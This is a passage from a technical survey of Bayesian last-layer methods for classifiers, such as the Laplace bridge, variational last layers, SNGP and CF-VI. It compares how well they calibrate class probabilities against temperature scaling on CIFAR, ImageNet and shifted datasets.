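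Sampling is more clearly better when the covariances between logits matter. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) cites tests by Yang and colleagues in which samples drawn with the full covariance outperformed both the probit approximation and the Laplace bridge. Daxberger and colleagues note that both formulas ignore correlations between logits, but add that the probit approximation still gives good results in deep learning.

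### The Laplace bridge

The mean-field formulas return one list of probabilities and don't show how much the head's possible predictions vary. The Laplace bridge returns a Dirichlet distribution over such lists, with one positive parameter $\gamma_k$ per class. The average probability of class $k$ is $\gamma_k$ divided by the sum of all the parameters, and a larger sum means less spread around that average. With two classes, parameters of (1, 1) and (100, 100) both average to 0.5, but under (1, 1) every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

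The physicist David MacKay showed in 1998 that a Dirichlet looks roughly Gaussian when expressed in logits. *Fast Predictive Uncertainty for Classification with Bayesian Deep Networks* (2020) reverses his approximation, so that a Gaussian over $K$ logits gives the parameters of a Dirichlet:

$$\gamma_k = \frac{1}{\sigma_k^2}\left(1 - \frac{2}{K} + \frac{e^{\mu_k}}{K^2}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-\mu_j}\right)$$

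This takes very little computation, and entropy and mutual information have exact formulas under a Dirichlet. The averages are less reliable. If all the logits have the same variance, the factor $1/\sigma_k^2$ cancels when we divide by the sum, so the variance changes the Dirichlet's spread but not its average. In the binary example, the average is therefore 0.88, the same as the mean-weight prediction.

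The constant $1 - 2/K$ causes more trouble as the number of classes grows. With 1,000 classes, equal variances, one logit at 10 and the rest at 0, softmax gives the leading class a probability of 0.96. The bridge gives that class a parameter of 23 and each of the others a parameter of about 1, so the leading class's probability is only 0.02.

Mucsányi and colleagues tested a version that first rescales the logits according to their total variance but keeps the same constant. Its ECE on CIFAR-10 was 0.59, and its KL divergence from the 10,000-sample average on ImageNet was 1.79, more than fifty times that of the mean-field formula. Daxberger and colleagues call the bridge a richer approximation than the probit one, and it is richer in that it also describes the spread. But given these results, I would not recommend it for class probabilities.

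### Changing the output function

Mucsányi and colleagues keep softmax's division by the total but replace the exponential with $\Phi$ or the sigmoid, both of which have good formulas for their averages. With $\Phi$, the averaged prediction is

$$\bar p_k \approx \frac{\Phi\bigl(\mu_k/\sqrt{1+\sigma_k^2}\bigr)}{\sum_{j} \Phi\bigl(\mu_j/\sqrt{1+\sigma_j^2}\bigr)}.$$

The sigmoid version puts the probit approximation in place of each $\Phi$ term.

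Both versions are approximations because they average the numerator and the total separately, which is exact only if the total is the same in every draw. Exponentials can make the total vary enormously, and it reached the billions when Mucsányi and colleagues trained a network with them. $\Phi$ and the sigmoid can't exceed 1. The training loss, binary cross-entropy, also treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, which pushes the true class towards 1 and the others towards 0, so the total tends to stay near 1. For the sigmoid version, Mucsányi and colleagues prove that the error from the probit step does not grow with the number of classes as long as the logit means and variances stay within a fixed range. The rest of the error shrinks as the variance of the total shrinks.

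To test the formulas, they took a ResNet-50 that had already learned ImageNet with softmax, trained it for 50 more passes through the data with each new output function, and fitted a last-layer Laplace approximation. They then computed the averaged prediction for each network in four ways:

| Averaged prediction | ECE, sigmoid | ECE, Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Closed form | 0.0101 | 0.0114 |
| 10 samples | 0.0165 | 0.0112 |
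| 100 samples | 0.0153 | 0.0115 |
| 1,000 samples | 0.0153 | 0.0118 |

With $\Phi$, the four results are practically the same. With the sigmoid, the closed form has a lower ECE than any number of samples. It can't be the more accurate average, because the samples converge on the exact average and their ECE had already settled at 0.0153 with 100 samples. The closed form must therefore differ from the exact average in a way that happened to improve calibration on this network, so it is safe to conclude only that the formula did no harm.

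A more direct test is to compare each formula's prediction with an average of 10,000 samples. On ImageNet with a small vision transformer, the mean KL divergence was 0.0057 for $\Phi$ and 0.0064 for the sigmoid, compared with 0.033 for the mean-field formula. Each formula approximates the average for its own output function, so these divergences measure how accurate the approximations are, not which network predicts best.

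The new output functions also change how the network is trained. Even without a Bayesian head, the sigmoid ResNet-50 had an NLL of 0.915 on ImageNet, against 0.937 for softmax, so the training loss accounts for part of any improvement. The new functions don't always beat softmax. With Laplace heads on CIFAR-100, the NLL was 0.888 for $\Phi$, 0.922 for softmax and 0.942 for the sigmoid.

*Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) uses the same exact average of $\Phi$, but it gets class probabilities by treating the classes as independent yes-or-no variables and conditioning on exactly one of them being "yes", rather than by dividing each value by the total. Neither method gives the average of the softmax. If two classes have values of 0.8 and 0.4, dividing by the total gives 0.67 and 0.33, while conditioning gives 0.86 and 0.14.

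Mucsányi and colleagues name the loss of correlations between classes as a limit of their method. The formulas use only the variance of each logit, so they can't represent two dog breeds whose logits rise and fall together. They do recover a measure of disagreement, by choosing the Dirichlet whose averages and spread match those of the class values. The mutual information then follows from the parameters:

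$$\mathrm{MI} = \sum_k \frac{\gamma_k}{\gamma_0}\Bigl(\ln\frac{\gamma_0}{\gamma_k} + \psi(\gamma_k + 1) - \psi(\gamma_0 + 1)\Bigr), \qquad \gamma_0 = \sum_k \gamma_k$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Parameters of (1, 1) give 0.19 and parameters of (100, 100) give 0.0025, although the mean probability is 0.5 in both cases.

### Variational Bayesian last layers

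Variational Bayesian last layers, from Harrison and colleagues, avoid sampling during training. Whether they also avoid it at prediction time depends on the version.

The discriminative version is an ordinary softmax head with a Gaussian distribution over its weights. Variational training requires the expected log-probability of the correct class $y$, which is $\mu_y - \mathbb{E}[\log \sum_k e^{z_k}]$. The second term has no closed form, but a logarithm is concave, so Jensen's inequality allows the expectation to move inside it at the price of a lower bound. The average of each exponential is then exact:

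$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p(y \mid x, w)\bigr] \ge \mu_y - \log \sum_k e^{\mu_k + v_k/2}$$

Here $v_k$ is the variance of the logit of class $k$. The bound avoids the gradient noise that random draws cause in Bayes by Backprop but introduces a bias.

That bias can be large. In the binary example, with the second logit held at 0 and the first class correct, the true expected log-probability is −0.36 and the bound is −2.02. With a variance of 0.04 instead of 4, the values are −0.129 and −0.145. The bound is therefore accurate only when the variance is fairly small. It also penalises variance more than the exact objective does, which pushes training towards a narrower posterior. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds exist, but chose this one for its simplicity.

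Most of the computation goes into the variances. With a full covariance matrix for each class, the number of operations needed to compute $v_k = \phi^{\top} S_k \phi$ for all classes grows with the number of classes times the square of the feature width. For ten classes and 640 features, that is about 4 million multiply-adds. For 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, it is about 4 billion, as many as the whole ResNet-50 backbone. Diagonal covariances reduce the work to roughly that of an ordinary head. *probly* uses full matrices for CIFAR-10 and diagonal ones for ImageNet. Harrison and colleagues found that a training step on CIFAR-10 took 5.2% longer than with a deterministic head.

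The training bound cannot be used for prediction, because it bounds an expected logarithm and does not give class probabilities. The discriminative version of variational Bayesian last layers therefore still has to average a softmax over Gaussian logits, which Harrison and colleagues do by sampling the last layer. Only the training of this version is closed-form, although Gillis and Trappenberg list variational Bayesian last layers among the closed-form methods.

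The generative version has a closed form for prediction as well. It models the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud and puts a distribution over the centre of each cloud. For a new input, uncertainty about the centre simply adds to the spread of the cloud:

$$p(\phi \mid y) = \mathcal{N}(\phi;\, \bar\mu_y,\, \Sigma + S_y)$$

$\bar\mu_y$ is the estimated centre of class $y$, $\Sigma$ is the spread of the features and $S_y$ is the uncertainty about that centre. Bayes' rule combines the class densities with the class frequencies to give class probabilities without sampling.

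Suppose there is one feature and two equally common classes, centred at 2 and −2, each with a standard deviation of 1. If both centres are known exactly, an input at 0 gets a probability of 0.5 for each class. If the second centre instead has a variance of 1, the predictive distribution for that class is wider, and its probability rises to 0.66. Uncertainty about a class's centre can therefore raise its probability, which would not happen if uncertainty only divided the logits.

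| Step | Discriminative version | Generative version |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | closed-form bound | closed-form bound |
| Logits or class densities for a new input | exact formula | exact formula |
| Averaged prediction | samples or a further approximation | exact formula |

The generative version needs stronger assumptions to do this. The features of each class have to be roughly Gaussian. Harrison and colleagues also found no practical way to handle full covariances with quadratic complexity, so they restrict $\Sigma$ and $S_y$ to diagonal matrices.

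### SNGP: variance from distance

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which predicts in one pass. SNGP is designed to make uncertainty grow with an input's distance from the training data, which requires changes to the backbone as well as the head.

If a backbone maps an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one, no head can distinguish them. Spectral normalisation works against this by limiting how much each layer can stretch distances. After each training step, the program estimates the largest singular value of the layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If this value exceeds a chosen limit $c$, the program multiplies the weights by $c$ divided by the value, as *Understanding Uncertainty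 in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) describes.

In a residual network, each block adds a correction to its own input, and limiting how much that correction stretches distances also prevents collapse. If the correction stretches distances by a factor of at most $c = 0.5$, the block multiplies the distance between two inputs by between 0.5 and 1.5. This guarantee weakens with depth, since ten such blocks could shrink the distance by a factor of about 1,000.

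The head is an approximate Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which nearby inputs get similar outputs. An exact one would be too slow for a large dataset, so SNGP passes the backbone's features $h$ through a fixed random layer,

$$\phi = \cos(Wh + b),$$

where training never changes $W$ and $b$. Two inputs with similar $h$ get similar random features, and distant ones get nearly unrelated features. A linear softmax head on $\phi$ then behaves approximately like a Gaussian process, and the Laplace approximation supplies its covariance. In the form that Mucsányi and colleagues use, every logit has the same variance,

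$$v = \phi^{\top}\bigl(\Psi^{\top}\Psi + I\bigr)^{-1}\phi,$$

where the rows of $\Psi$ are the random features of the training examples. If 99 training examples share one feature vector of length 1, a new input with the same vector has a variance of 0.01. An input whose vector is at right angles to it has a variance of 1.

According to Gillis and Trappenberg, SNGP predicts with the mean-field softmax by default, although it can also sample from the same Gaussian. All the logits have the same variance, so the short form divides them by the same number, and adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. The division changes the confidence but not the predicted label, which is always that of the mean weights.

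SNGP takes more work to train than a Laplace head. The backbone needs spectral normalisation from the start, and inverting the covariance matrix takes time proportional to the cube of the number of random features. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) presents SNGP as a simple, practical baseline and says that closely matching an exact Gaussian process was not the goal.

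### CF-VI: the exact output of a hidden layer

All the formulas so far require Gaussian logits, but a head with a random hidden layer doesn't have them. In November 2026, *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* introduced CF-VI, which computes the exact distribution of each output of a head that has one hidden layer with random weights and ReLU units, followed by a deterministic linear layer.

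The method describes each random number $X$ by its characteristic function, $\varphi_X(t) = \mathbb{E}[e^{itX}]$, which is the Fourier transform of its probability density. This function determines the distribution completely, and it makes sums easy: the characteristic function of a sum of independent numbers is the product of their characteristic functions. The computation has four steps:

1. Multiply the characteristic functions of a hidden unit's weights, each scaled by its feature, to get that of the unit's input.
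2. Apply the ReLU. It moves all the probability below zero to a single point at zero, and an operation called the Hilbert transform gives the resulting characteristic function. With Gaussian weights, this has an exact formula.
3. Multiply across the hidden units, each scaled by its output weight, to get the characteristic function of a logit.
4. If the density itself is necessary, invert the Fourier transform numerically.

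Earlier sampling-free methods use moment matching, which computes the mean and variance of a layer's outputs and then treats the outputs as Gaussian. If the input to a ReLU unit is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, its output has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58. A Gaussian with those moments puts a quarter of its probability below zero, although a ReLU output is never negative. It also gives an output above 3 a probability of about 4 in a million, when the true probability is 1,300 in a million.

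Adding up many units brings the total closer to a Gaussian, but the tails can still depend on a few units that are rarely active. In the paper's most extreme example, a model of French motor insurance claims, moment matching underestimated the fitted model's probability of a claim above 80,000 euros for high-risk drivers by a factor of about 100 million, as did an average of 1,000 samples. Matching the exact calculation took 100 billion samples.

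Class probabilities are much less sensitive to tails than insurance losses. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so an event with a chance of one in a thousand can't change the average by more than 0.001, however extreme the logit becomes. More generally, replacing one logit distribution with another changes the averaged probability by at most the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in any event's probability under the two distributions. In the paper's regression network with 128 hidden units, this distance between moment matching and sampling was 0.017 on average and 0.064 at worst. In a binary classifier with the same mismatch, the error in the averaged probability would be no larger than these distances.

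The method is also not exact for classification. Characteristic functions give exact averages of powers and exponentials of a single output, which is enough for Gaussian, Poisson and Gamma models. The softmax log-likelihood contains the logarithm of a sum over all the outputs, which cannot be split into such terms. CF-VI therefore trains classifiers with the same Jensen bound as variational Bayesian last layers, except that the average of each exponential is exact for non-Gaussian outputs too. Averaging the softmax at prediction time requires the joint distribution of the logits, because they share the same hidden units, but the four steps give only the distribution of each logit separately. The paper has no closed form for this average, though it reports calibration results for CIFAR classifiers.

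### When logit sampling is the simpler choice

The methods differ in what they assume and in how much of the training they change:

| Method | Main assumptions | Changes to training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field softmax | rival classes can be averaged one at a time; the short form also ignores covariances | none |
| Laplace bridge | a Dirichlet fits the class probabilities; no covariances | none |
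| Normalised sigmoid or Φ | the total of the class values barely varies; no covariances | new output function and loss |
| Variational last layer, discriminative | the Jensen bound is close enough; no covariances between classes | new loss |
| Variational last layer, generative | each class has Gaussian features with a diagonal covariance | new head and loss |
| SNGP | feature distance reflects unfamiliarity; all classes have the same variance | new head and constrained backbone |
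| CF-VI | hidden units are independent for a given input | new head and loss |

For a linear head on a large backbone, speed is a weak reason to accept these assumptions. In timings by Mucsányi and colleagues on ResNet-50, the mean-field formula adds 0.03% to the time for a large batch and 1.15% for a single image, while a hundred logit samples add about 1% and 6%. Sampling also works with the network's existing softmax head, keeps the covariances if the posterior contains them, and gives the mutual information from the same draws.

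A formula has a greater advantage over sampling when the network is small, because sampling takes a larger share of the time, or when the chip lacks a fast source of random numbers. The advantage is also greater when the averaged prediction is part of the training loss, because sampling would add noise to every gradient. With full covariances and very many classes, a formula needs far less computation than sampling. For 10,000 classes, the pairwise mean-field formula has 100 million terms, about 1/40 of the number of multiply-adds in a ResNet-50 pass, whereas drawing correlated logits takes many times as much computation as the pass.

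## What a Bayesian head adds to calibration

Averaging over uncertain logits usually lowers a classifier's confidence, and it lowers it most where the logits vary most. In the binary example, the mean-weight prediction has a confidence of 0.88. Averaging lowers this to 0.84 if the logit has a variance of 1, 0.78 if the variance is 4 and 0.68 if it is 16.

Whether this helps depends on how often such predictions are right. If 80% of them are, the head is overconfident by 8 percentage points without averaging. Averaging with a variance of 4 makes it underconfident by 2 points, which is an improvement, but a variance of 16 makes it underconfident by 12, which is worse than not averaging.

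With several classes, averaging pulls the probabilities towards equality when all the logits are about equally uncertain. If only one logit is very uncertain, averaging can raise that class's probability instead. In the toy photograph, "fox" has a probability of 0.09. If its logit alone had a very large variance, about half of the draws would put nearly all the probability on "fox" and the rest would put almost none on it, so the average would be close to 0.5.

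To improve calibration, a posterior needs roughly the right variance overall and should have more variance on the inputs where the head is most overconfident. A single fitted number can also correct the overall level of confidence, so the case for a Bayesian head depends mainly on how it adjusts confidence on individual inputs.

### Heads compared on the same frozen features

*Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* compares several heads on the same frozen Wide ResNet backbone, so backbone differences can't explain the results. CF-VI's random hidden layer has 64 units, and the deterministic head has the same layer with fixed weights. The paper computes expected calibration error (ECE) with 15 equal-width bins.

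| Head | ECE, CIFAR-100 | NLL, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | ECE, CIFAR-10 | NLL, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 5.56% | 0.782 | 81.70% | 2.50% | 0.169 |
| CF-VI | 3.14% | 0.790 | 81.27% | 2.45% | 0.173 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 4.84% | 0.809 | 81.23% | 1.90% | 0.160 |
| Variational last layer | 5.43% | 0.818 | 81.58% | 1.88% | 0.154 |
| MC-Dropout | 7.43% | 1.070 | 81.35% | 3.03% | 0.293 |
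| Moment matching | 7.94% | 0.847 | 81.34% | 1.45% | 0.159 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 29.29% | 1.109 | 81.69% | 1.32% | 0.149 |

On CIFAR-100, CF-VI's ECE is 44% lower than the deterministic head's, a difference far larger than the variation between runs. Bayes by Backprop lowers ECE by 0.7 points relative to the deterministic head, but its standard deviation is 0.55 points. The variational last layer has about the same ECE as the deterministic head, and the other three Bayesian heads are worse calibrated.

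None of the Bayesian heads beats the deterministic head's NLL on CIFAR-100, although CF-VI's NLL is within run-to-run variation of it. The order is very different on CIFAR-10, where the Laplace head has the best ECE and NLL and CF-VI loses its lead. Accuracy differs by at most half a point on CIFAR-100 and a tenth of a point on CIFAR-10, so the large differences in NLL come from the predicted probabilities rather than the predicted labels.

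The heads also differ in how they learn their weights, which makes it hard to attribute CF-VI's result to averaging. MC-Dropout also averages its predictions, yet its ECE is higher than the deterministic head's. The comparison does not include predictions from each head's mean weights, which could be compared with its averaged predictions to separate the effect of averaging from the effect of training.

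### Why the Laplace head is best on one dataset and worst on the other

At least 11 points of the Laplace head's 29.3% ECE on CIFAR-100 must come from underconfident bins. Confidence can't exceed 1, so an overconfident bin can't add more to the ECE than the share of all predictions that are wrong and fall in that bin. Together, overconfident bins can therefore add no more than the head's overall error rate of 18.3%, and underconfident bins must account for the rest. If every bin is underconfident, the head's average confidence is about 52%, compared with an accuracy of about 82%.

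On CIFAR-10, softening the predictions a little helps, because the deterministic head is right 96% of the time and probably somewhat too confident. On CIFAR-100, the Laplace head softens them far too much. Harrison and colleagues found the same reversal in 2024 with the same type of backbone. In their results, adding a Laplace head lowered the ECE from 2.8% to 1.0% on CIFAR-10 but raised it from 10.7% to 21.0% on CIFAR-100.

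The number of classes probably explains part of this. Suppose a head gives its top class a probability of 0.80, and independent noise with a variance of 1 is then added to every logit. With two classes, the average probability of the top class falls to 0.74. With 100 classes, and the remaining probability spread evenly over the other 99, it falls to 0.68. The noise multiplies the exponential of each logit by 1.65 on average, and over 99 classes the high and low draws mostly cancel, so the sum of those exponentials is reliably about 1.65 times as large. CIFAR-100 also has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so the data constrain each class's weights less tightly.

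The prior precision $\lambda$ also matters because it sets the variance in weight directions that the data don't constrain. David (2025), in *Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested last-layer Laplace on CIFAR-100 with two ways of choosing $\lambda$. Selecting it by marginal likelihood gave a precision of about 4.9 and an ECE of 26.2% or 36.8%, depending on how the head computed its average, compared with 9.6% for the deterministic network. David then tried 100 values between 0.0001 and 10,000 and kept the one with the best NLL on held-out images. For all three networks, this was 10,000, the largest value tried. At that precision the weights hardly vary, so the Laplace head gave nearly the same predictions as the deterministic one and the same ECE of 9.6%.

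The second result is stronger evidence against the Laplace head than the first. The deterministic network was overconfident, and dividing its logits by a single number improved its NLL from 1.040 to 0.960, so lowering confidence helped. The smaller precisions also lower confidence, but none of them improved held-out NLL. The Laplace head seems to have lowered confidence on the wrong inputs or moved probability to the wrong classes. However, David measured the curvature on only a subset of the training images, which makes the posterior wider than it should be, so a full fit might do better.

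*Exact Bayesian layers* does not report how it set the Laplace head's prior precision, so a poor choice could account for much of the 29.3%. Choosing the precision by marginal likelihood can also give a poor value, because the result can depend on how the weights are scaled. For Laplace approximations over all layers, Pal and Rai found that rescaling the weights can change the chosen precision more than training a new network does.

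### Temperature scaling, the cheap rival

Temperature scaling replaces the logits $z$ with $z/T$ before the softmax, where $T$ is a single positive number used for all inputs. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the toy photograph has a probability of 0.67 for "cat" at $T = 1$ and 0.51 at $T = 2$. The predicted label never changes, because dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in the same order.

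Fitting the temperature takes one pass through a set of labelled examples that the network did not train on:

1. Run the examples through the network and save their logits.
2. Compute the average NLL of the labels for a trial value of $T$.
3. Adjust $T$ until the NLL stops falling.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that this search is easy. As a function of $1/T$, the average NLL is convex, so it has no false minimum where the search could get stuck. At the best temperature,

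$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_T(y_i \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H\bigl(p_T(\cdot \mid x_i)\bigr).$$

The left side is the loss on the $n$ held-out labels. The right side is the average entropy of the scaled predictions, which is the loss they would have if they were correct probabilities. If the loss is larger than the entropy, the network is overconfident and $T$ has to rise.

Temperature scaling can go wrong if the network labels every held-out example correctly, which can easily happen when the held-out set is small. The NLL then keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the scaled network's confidence in every prediction approaches 1. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping $T$ at or above 1 to prevent this.

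Temperature scaling with a single temperature can't be adjusted for individual inputs. With the original toy head, a temperature of 2 lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.67 to 0.51 on the snowy photograph and from 0.71 to 0.55 on the snowless one, although the training data leave only the snowy prediction in doubt. Averaging over the two toy heads changes only the snowy prediction.

*Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* makes the connection exact for its own head, IBProbit, which divides every class score by

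$$s(x) = \sqrt{1 + q\|x\|^2 + x^{\top}\Sigma x}.$$

Here $x$ is the feature vector, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the weights and $q$ is a small amount of noise the method adds to the weights at each training step. Temperature scaling is the special case in which $s$ is the same for every input. A Bayesian head of this kind can therefore beat temperature scaling on calibration only if $s$ varies between inputs in a way that tracks overconfidence. Mattei and Loureiro list several other methods that set a temperature for each input by training a small neural network to choose it.

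### Bayesian heads against a temperature-scaled head

The fair baseline for a Bayesian head is a deterministic head with a fitted temperature. Fitting the temperature takes almost no computation, and applying it adds one division per logit at prediction. An unscaled deterministic head is a weak baseline because a Bayesian head can outperform it just by lowering every confidence by about the same amount.

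The frozen-feature table has no temperature-scaled row, which leaves CF-VI's advantage in doubt. In David's experiments on CIFAR-100, a temperature of about 1.38 cut the deterministic network's ECE from 9.6% to 2.8%, a 71% reduction, compared with 44% for CF-VI. The two studies used different networks, so the percentages may not transfer, but scaling the deterministic head might have eliminated CF-VI's advantage. Scaling the Bayesian heads would also be useful. A temperature below 1 would probably remove much of the Laplace head's underconfidence and show whether its variance held useful information about individual inputs.

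IBProbit's tests do include the scaled opponent. They use frozen features from DINOv3, a family of pretrained image networks, and tune each method separately for each dataset. On five image tasks with 37 to 196 classes, a variational last layer never had a lower NLL than the temperature-scaled head when both used the largest backbone. IBProbit did better than both on all five. The table gives the NLL for two of these tasks and for CIFAR-100, which was part of a separate test:

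| Dataset | Temperature-scaled | Variational last layer | IBProbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 0.372 | 0.388 | 0.257 |
| Oxford Pets | 0.214 | 0.217 | 0.171 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.188 | 0.193 | 0.203 |

IBProbit's large NLL lead on Stanford Cars (photographs of 196 car models) comes mainly from higher accuracy rather than better calibration. Its accuracy was 92.9%, against 88.4% for the temperature-scaled head, and higher accuracy tends to lower NLL. Dividing all of an input's scores by $s(x)$ cannot change the predicted label, so the extra accuracy must come from better mean weights. On CIFAR-100, where the accuracies were nearly equal, IBProbit had the worst NLL of the three. With the smallest backbone, it also had a worse NLL than the temperature-scaled head on three of the five tasks, although every method used settings from the largest backbone.

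IBProbit's variance also depends on tuning. The method goes through the training data many times and treats each pass as new evidence, so without added noise the variance would shrink towards zero and the averaged prediction would approach the mean-weight prediction. The noise $q$ sets a lower limit on the variance, and the size of $q$ is chosen by a search on held-out data. Held-out labels therefore determine the overall amount of softening, as they do in temperature scaling.

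A posterior over the whole network can do slightly better than temperature scaling. David's method, which averages 25 sampled networks, had an ECE of 1.3% and an NLL of 0.951 on CIFAR-100, compared with 2.8% and 0.960 for temperature scaling. On ImageNet, temperature scaling was better on both scores. These results provide little evidence about the effect of making only the head's weights random.

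Bayesian heads have one practical advantage when labels are scarce, because maximizing the marginal likelihood sets the prior precision from the training data, whereas fitting a temperature requires held-out labels. But David's results show that the resulting precision can be very poor, and nobody would notice without held-out labels.

### Calibration on corrupted and shifted data

A temperature fitted on ordinary data corrects the network's overconfidence on that kind of data. If the images in deployment are blurred or unfamiliar, accuracy falls and the same correction may be too small. A Bayesian head could in principle adapt, because its variance grows when the features move in directions the training data did not constrain.

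David tested the temperature on CIFAR-100-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, to the test images at five levels of severity. The temperature came from clean images and stayed fixed. Averaged over all corruptions, it halved the ECE from 23.4% to 11.8% and lowered the NLL from 2.78 to 2.39. But the remaining error grew steadily with severity:

| Severity | Accuracy, temperature-scaled | ECE, temperature-scaled | ECE, 25 sampled networks |
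|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.1% | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 53.3% | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| 3 | 47.7% | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| 4 | 41.0% | 14.4% | 14.8% |
| 5 | 31.4% | 19.6% | 20.9% |

The temperature fitted on clean data still helps under corruption, but it no longer makes the network well calibrated. Sampling the whole network did not make it well calibrated either. Sampling had a small lead at mild corruption but lost it by severity 4, and its average NLL was worse, at 2.46. The test did not include a network with only a Bayesian head.

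For Bayesian heads, the closest controlled comparison comes from the IBProbit experiments on ImageNet. The researchers trained the largest DINOv3 backbone together with each head, then tested it on four shifted sets: artworks and other renditions, sketches, a new collection of ordinary photographs, and photographs that earlier networks tended to misclassify. They again set the temperature using unshifted images.

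| Head | NLL, ordinary images | NLL, shifted images | Accuracy, shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature-scaled | 0.389 | 0.719 | 83.2% |
| Variational last layer | 0.403 | 0.704 | 83.7% |
| IBProbit | 0.374 | 0.696 | 84.0% |

The variational last layer was worse than the temperature-scaled head on ordinary images and slightly better on the shifted ones. This is consistent with its variance adapting to unfamiliar inputs, but the evidence is weak. The layer's accuracy on the shifted images was half a point higher, which lowers the NLL by itself, and the gap of 0.016 is only about twice the standard deviation between runs. The results also varied between the shifted sets. On the sketches, IBProbit had the worst NLL of the three heads, at 1.33, and the variational last layer had the best, at 1.25.

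Older evidence from real-world shifts is just as mixed. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) tested Bayesian methods on WILDS, a collection of datasets whose test data come from new places, times or people. They used a signed ECE, which leaves out the absolute values, so overconfidence counts as negative and underconfidence as positive. In the earlier example with an ECE of 0.09, an underconfident bin contributed 0.01 and an overconfident bin contributed 0.08, so the signed ECE is 0.01 − 0.08 = −0.07.

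Last-layer Laplace was very well calibrated on photographs of animals from new camera locations. It tended to be overconfident on satellite images and microscope images of cells, whereas on CIFAR-100 it was underconfident. Bayes by Backprop in the last layer was no better calibrated than the deterministic network at spotting toxic comments, and it was clearly more overconfident when predicting the star ratings of reviews by new reviewers. Seligmann and colleagues also found that averaging several networks reduced confidence but did not always improve calibration, since some models that had been well calibrated became underconfident.

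### How much weight the ECE can bear

Researchers compute the ECE in different ways. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) uses 20 bins, while the frozen-feature comparison and David use 15. Some researchers also report an adaptive version in which each bin holds the same number of predictions. IBProbit's evaluation omits the ECE because its value depends on the bins.

This objection is weaker for large differences than for small ones. If a head is overconfident in every bin, the gaps all have the same sign, and their weighted sum is average confidence minus accuracy, wherever the bin edges lie. David's unscaled network, for example, had a calibration error of 9.64% with bins of equal width, with bins of equal size and with a measure that uses no bins. After temperature scaling, the first two measures gave 2.9% and 2.8%, but the third gave 1.7%. A different choice of bins would therefore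 not make the Laplace head, with an ECE of 29%, look well calibrated, but it might reorder heads that are within half a point of each other on CIFAR-10.

The ECE checks only the top class's probability, whatever bins it uses, so two heads can have the same ECE but very different probabilities for the other classes. Suppose a head wrongly gives "dog" a probability of 0.7 for a photograph of a cat. The ECE is the same whether "cat" gets 0.29 or 0.01, but the NLL is 1.24 in the first case and 4.61 in the second. David also computed a class-wise error, which checks the probabilities of all classes. Temperature scaling was marginally better on that measure than a version of his sampling method, but worse on the usual ECE.

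ECE can improve while NLL gets worse. Harrison and colleagues trained a variational last layer on CIFAR-100 either together with the backbone or on a backbone that was already trained. Accuracy was 80.7% in both cases. Training the layer and backbone together gave a better ECE (4.0% versus 6.3%) but a worse NLL (0.913 versus 0.831).

ECE and NLL can also disagree about methods that only adjust a finished network's probabilities. *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies several of these methods to a small image network on CIFAR-10. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the probabilities, cut the ECE from 4% to 1%, but the NLL rose from 0.254 to 0.265, which is within the variation between runs. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve, had a higher ECE of 2% but a much better NLL of 0.194. Someone choosing by ECE would have picked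 isotonic regression, even though its probabilities were clearly worse.

A low ECE also means less if the researchers used ECE to choose the settings. Mucsányi and colleagues did this for their CIFAR-10 Laplace head, so its ECE of about 1% shows how well calibrated a Laplace head can be when tuned for ECE. It might be less well calibrated with settings chosen another way.

On CIFAR-100, CF-VI lowers ECE by more than binning could explain, so its confidence in the top class matches accuracy better than the deterministic head's does. But its NLL is no better, so there is no sign that its full set of predicted probabilities is more accurate.

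## Whether sampling helps find errors and unfamiliar inputs

Finding errors depends on how a classifier's confidence ranks its answers. Temperature scaling hardly changes that ranking, so a hospital that has doctors review the least confident predictions will still send them nearly the same scans after rescaling. A Bayesian head can change the ranking because the variance of its logits differs from one input to the next.

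Suppose a binary head gives input A a logit with mean 2 and variance 4, as in the earlier binary example, and input B a logit with mean 1.5 and variance 0.1.

| Confidence | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-weight prediction | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Same, with a temperature of 2 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Averaged prediction | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Averaging ranks B as more confident than A, which no temperature can do with two classes. This is an improvement only if the classifier is wrong more often on inputs like A. That is plausible, because a high variance means that the training data left the logit poorly constrained, but only a test can confirm it.

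### What a few samples gain and lose

*Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of predicting from the same mean-field Gaussian posterior. The posterior covers the whole network, not only the head, so every sample takes a full forward pass.

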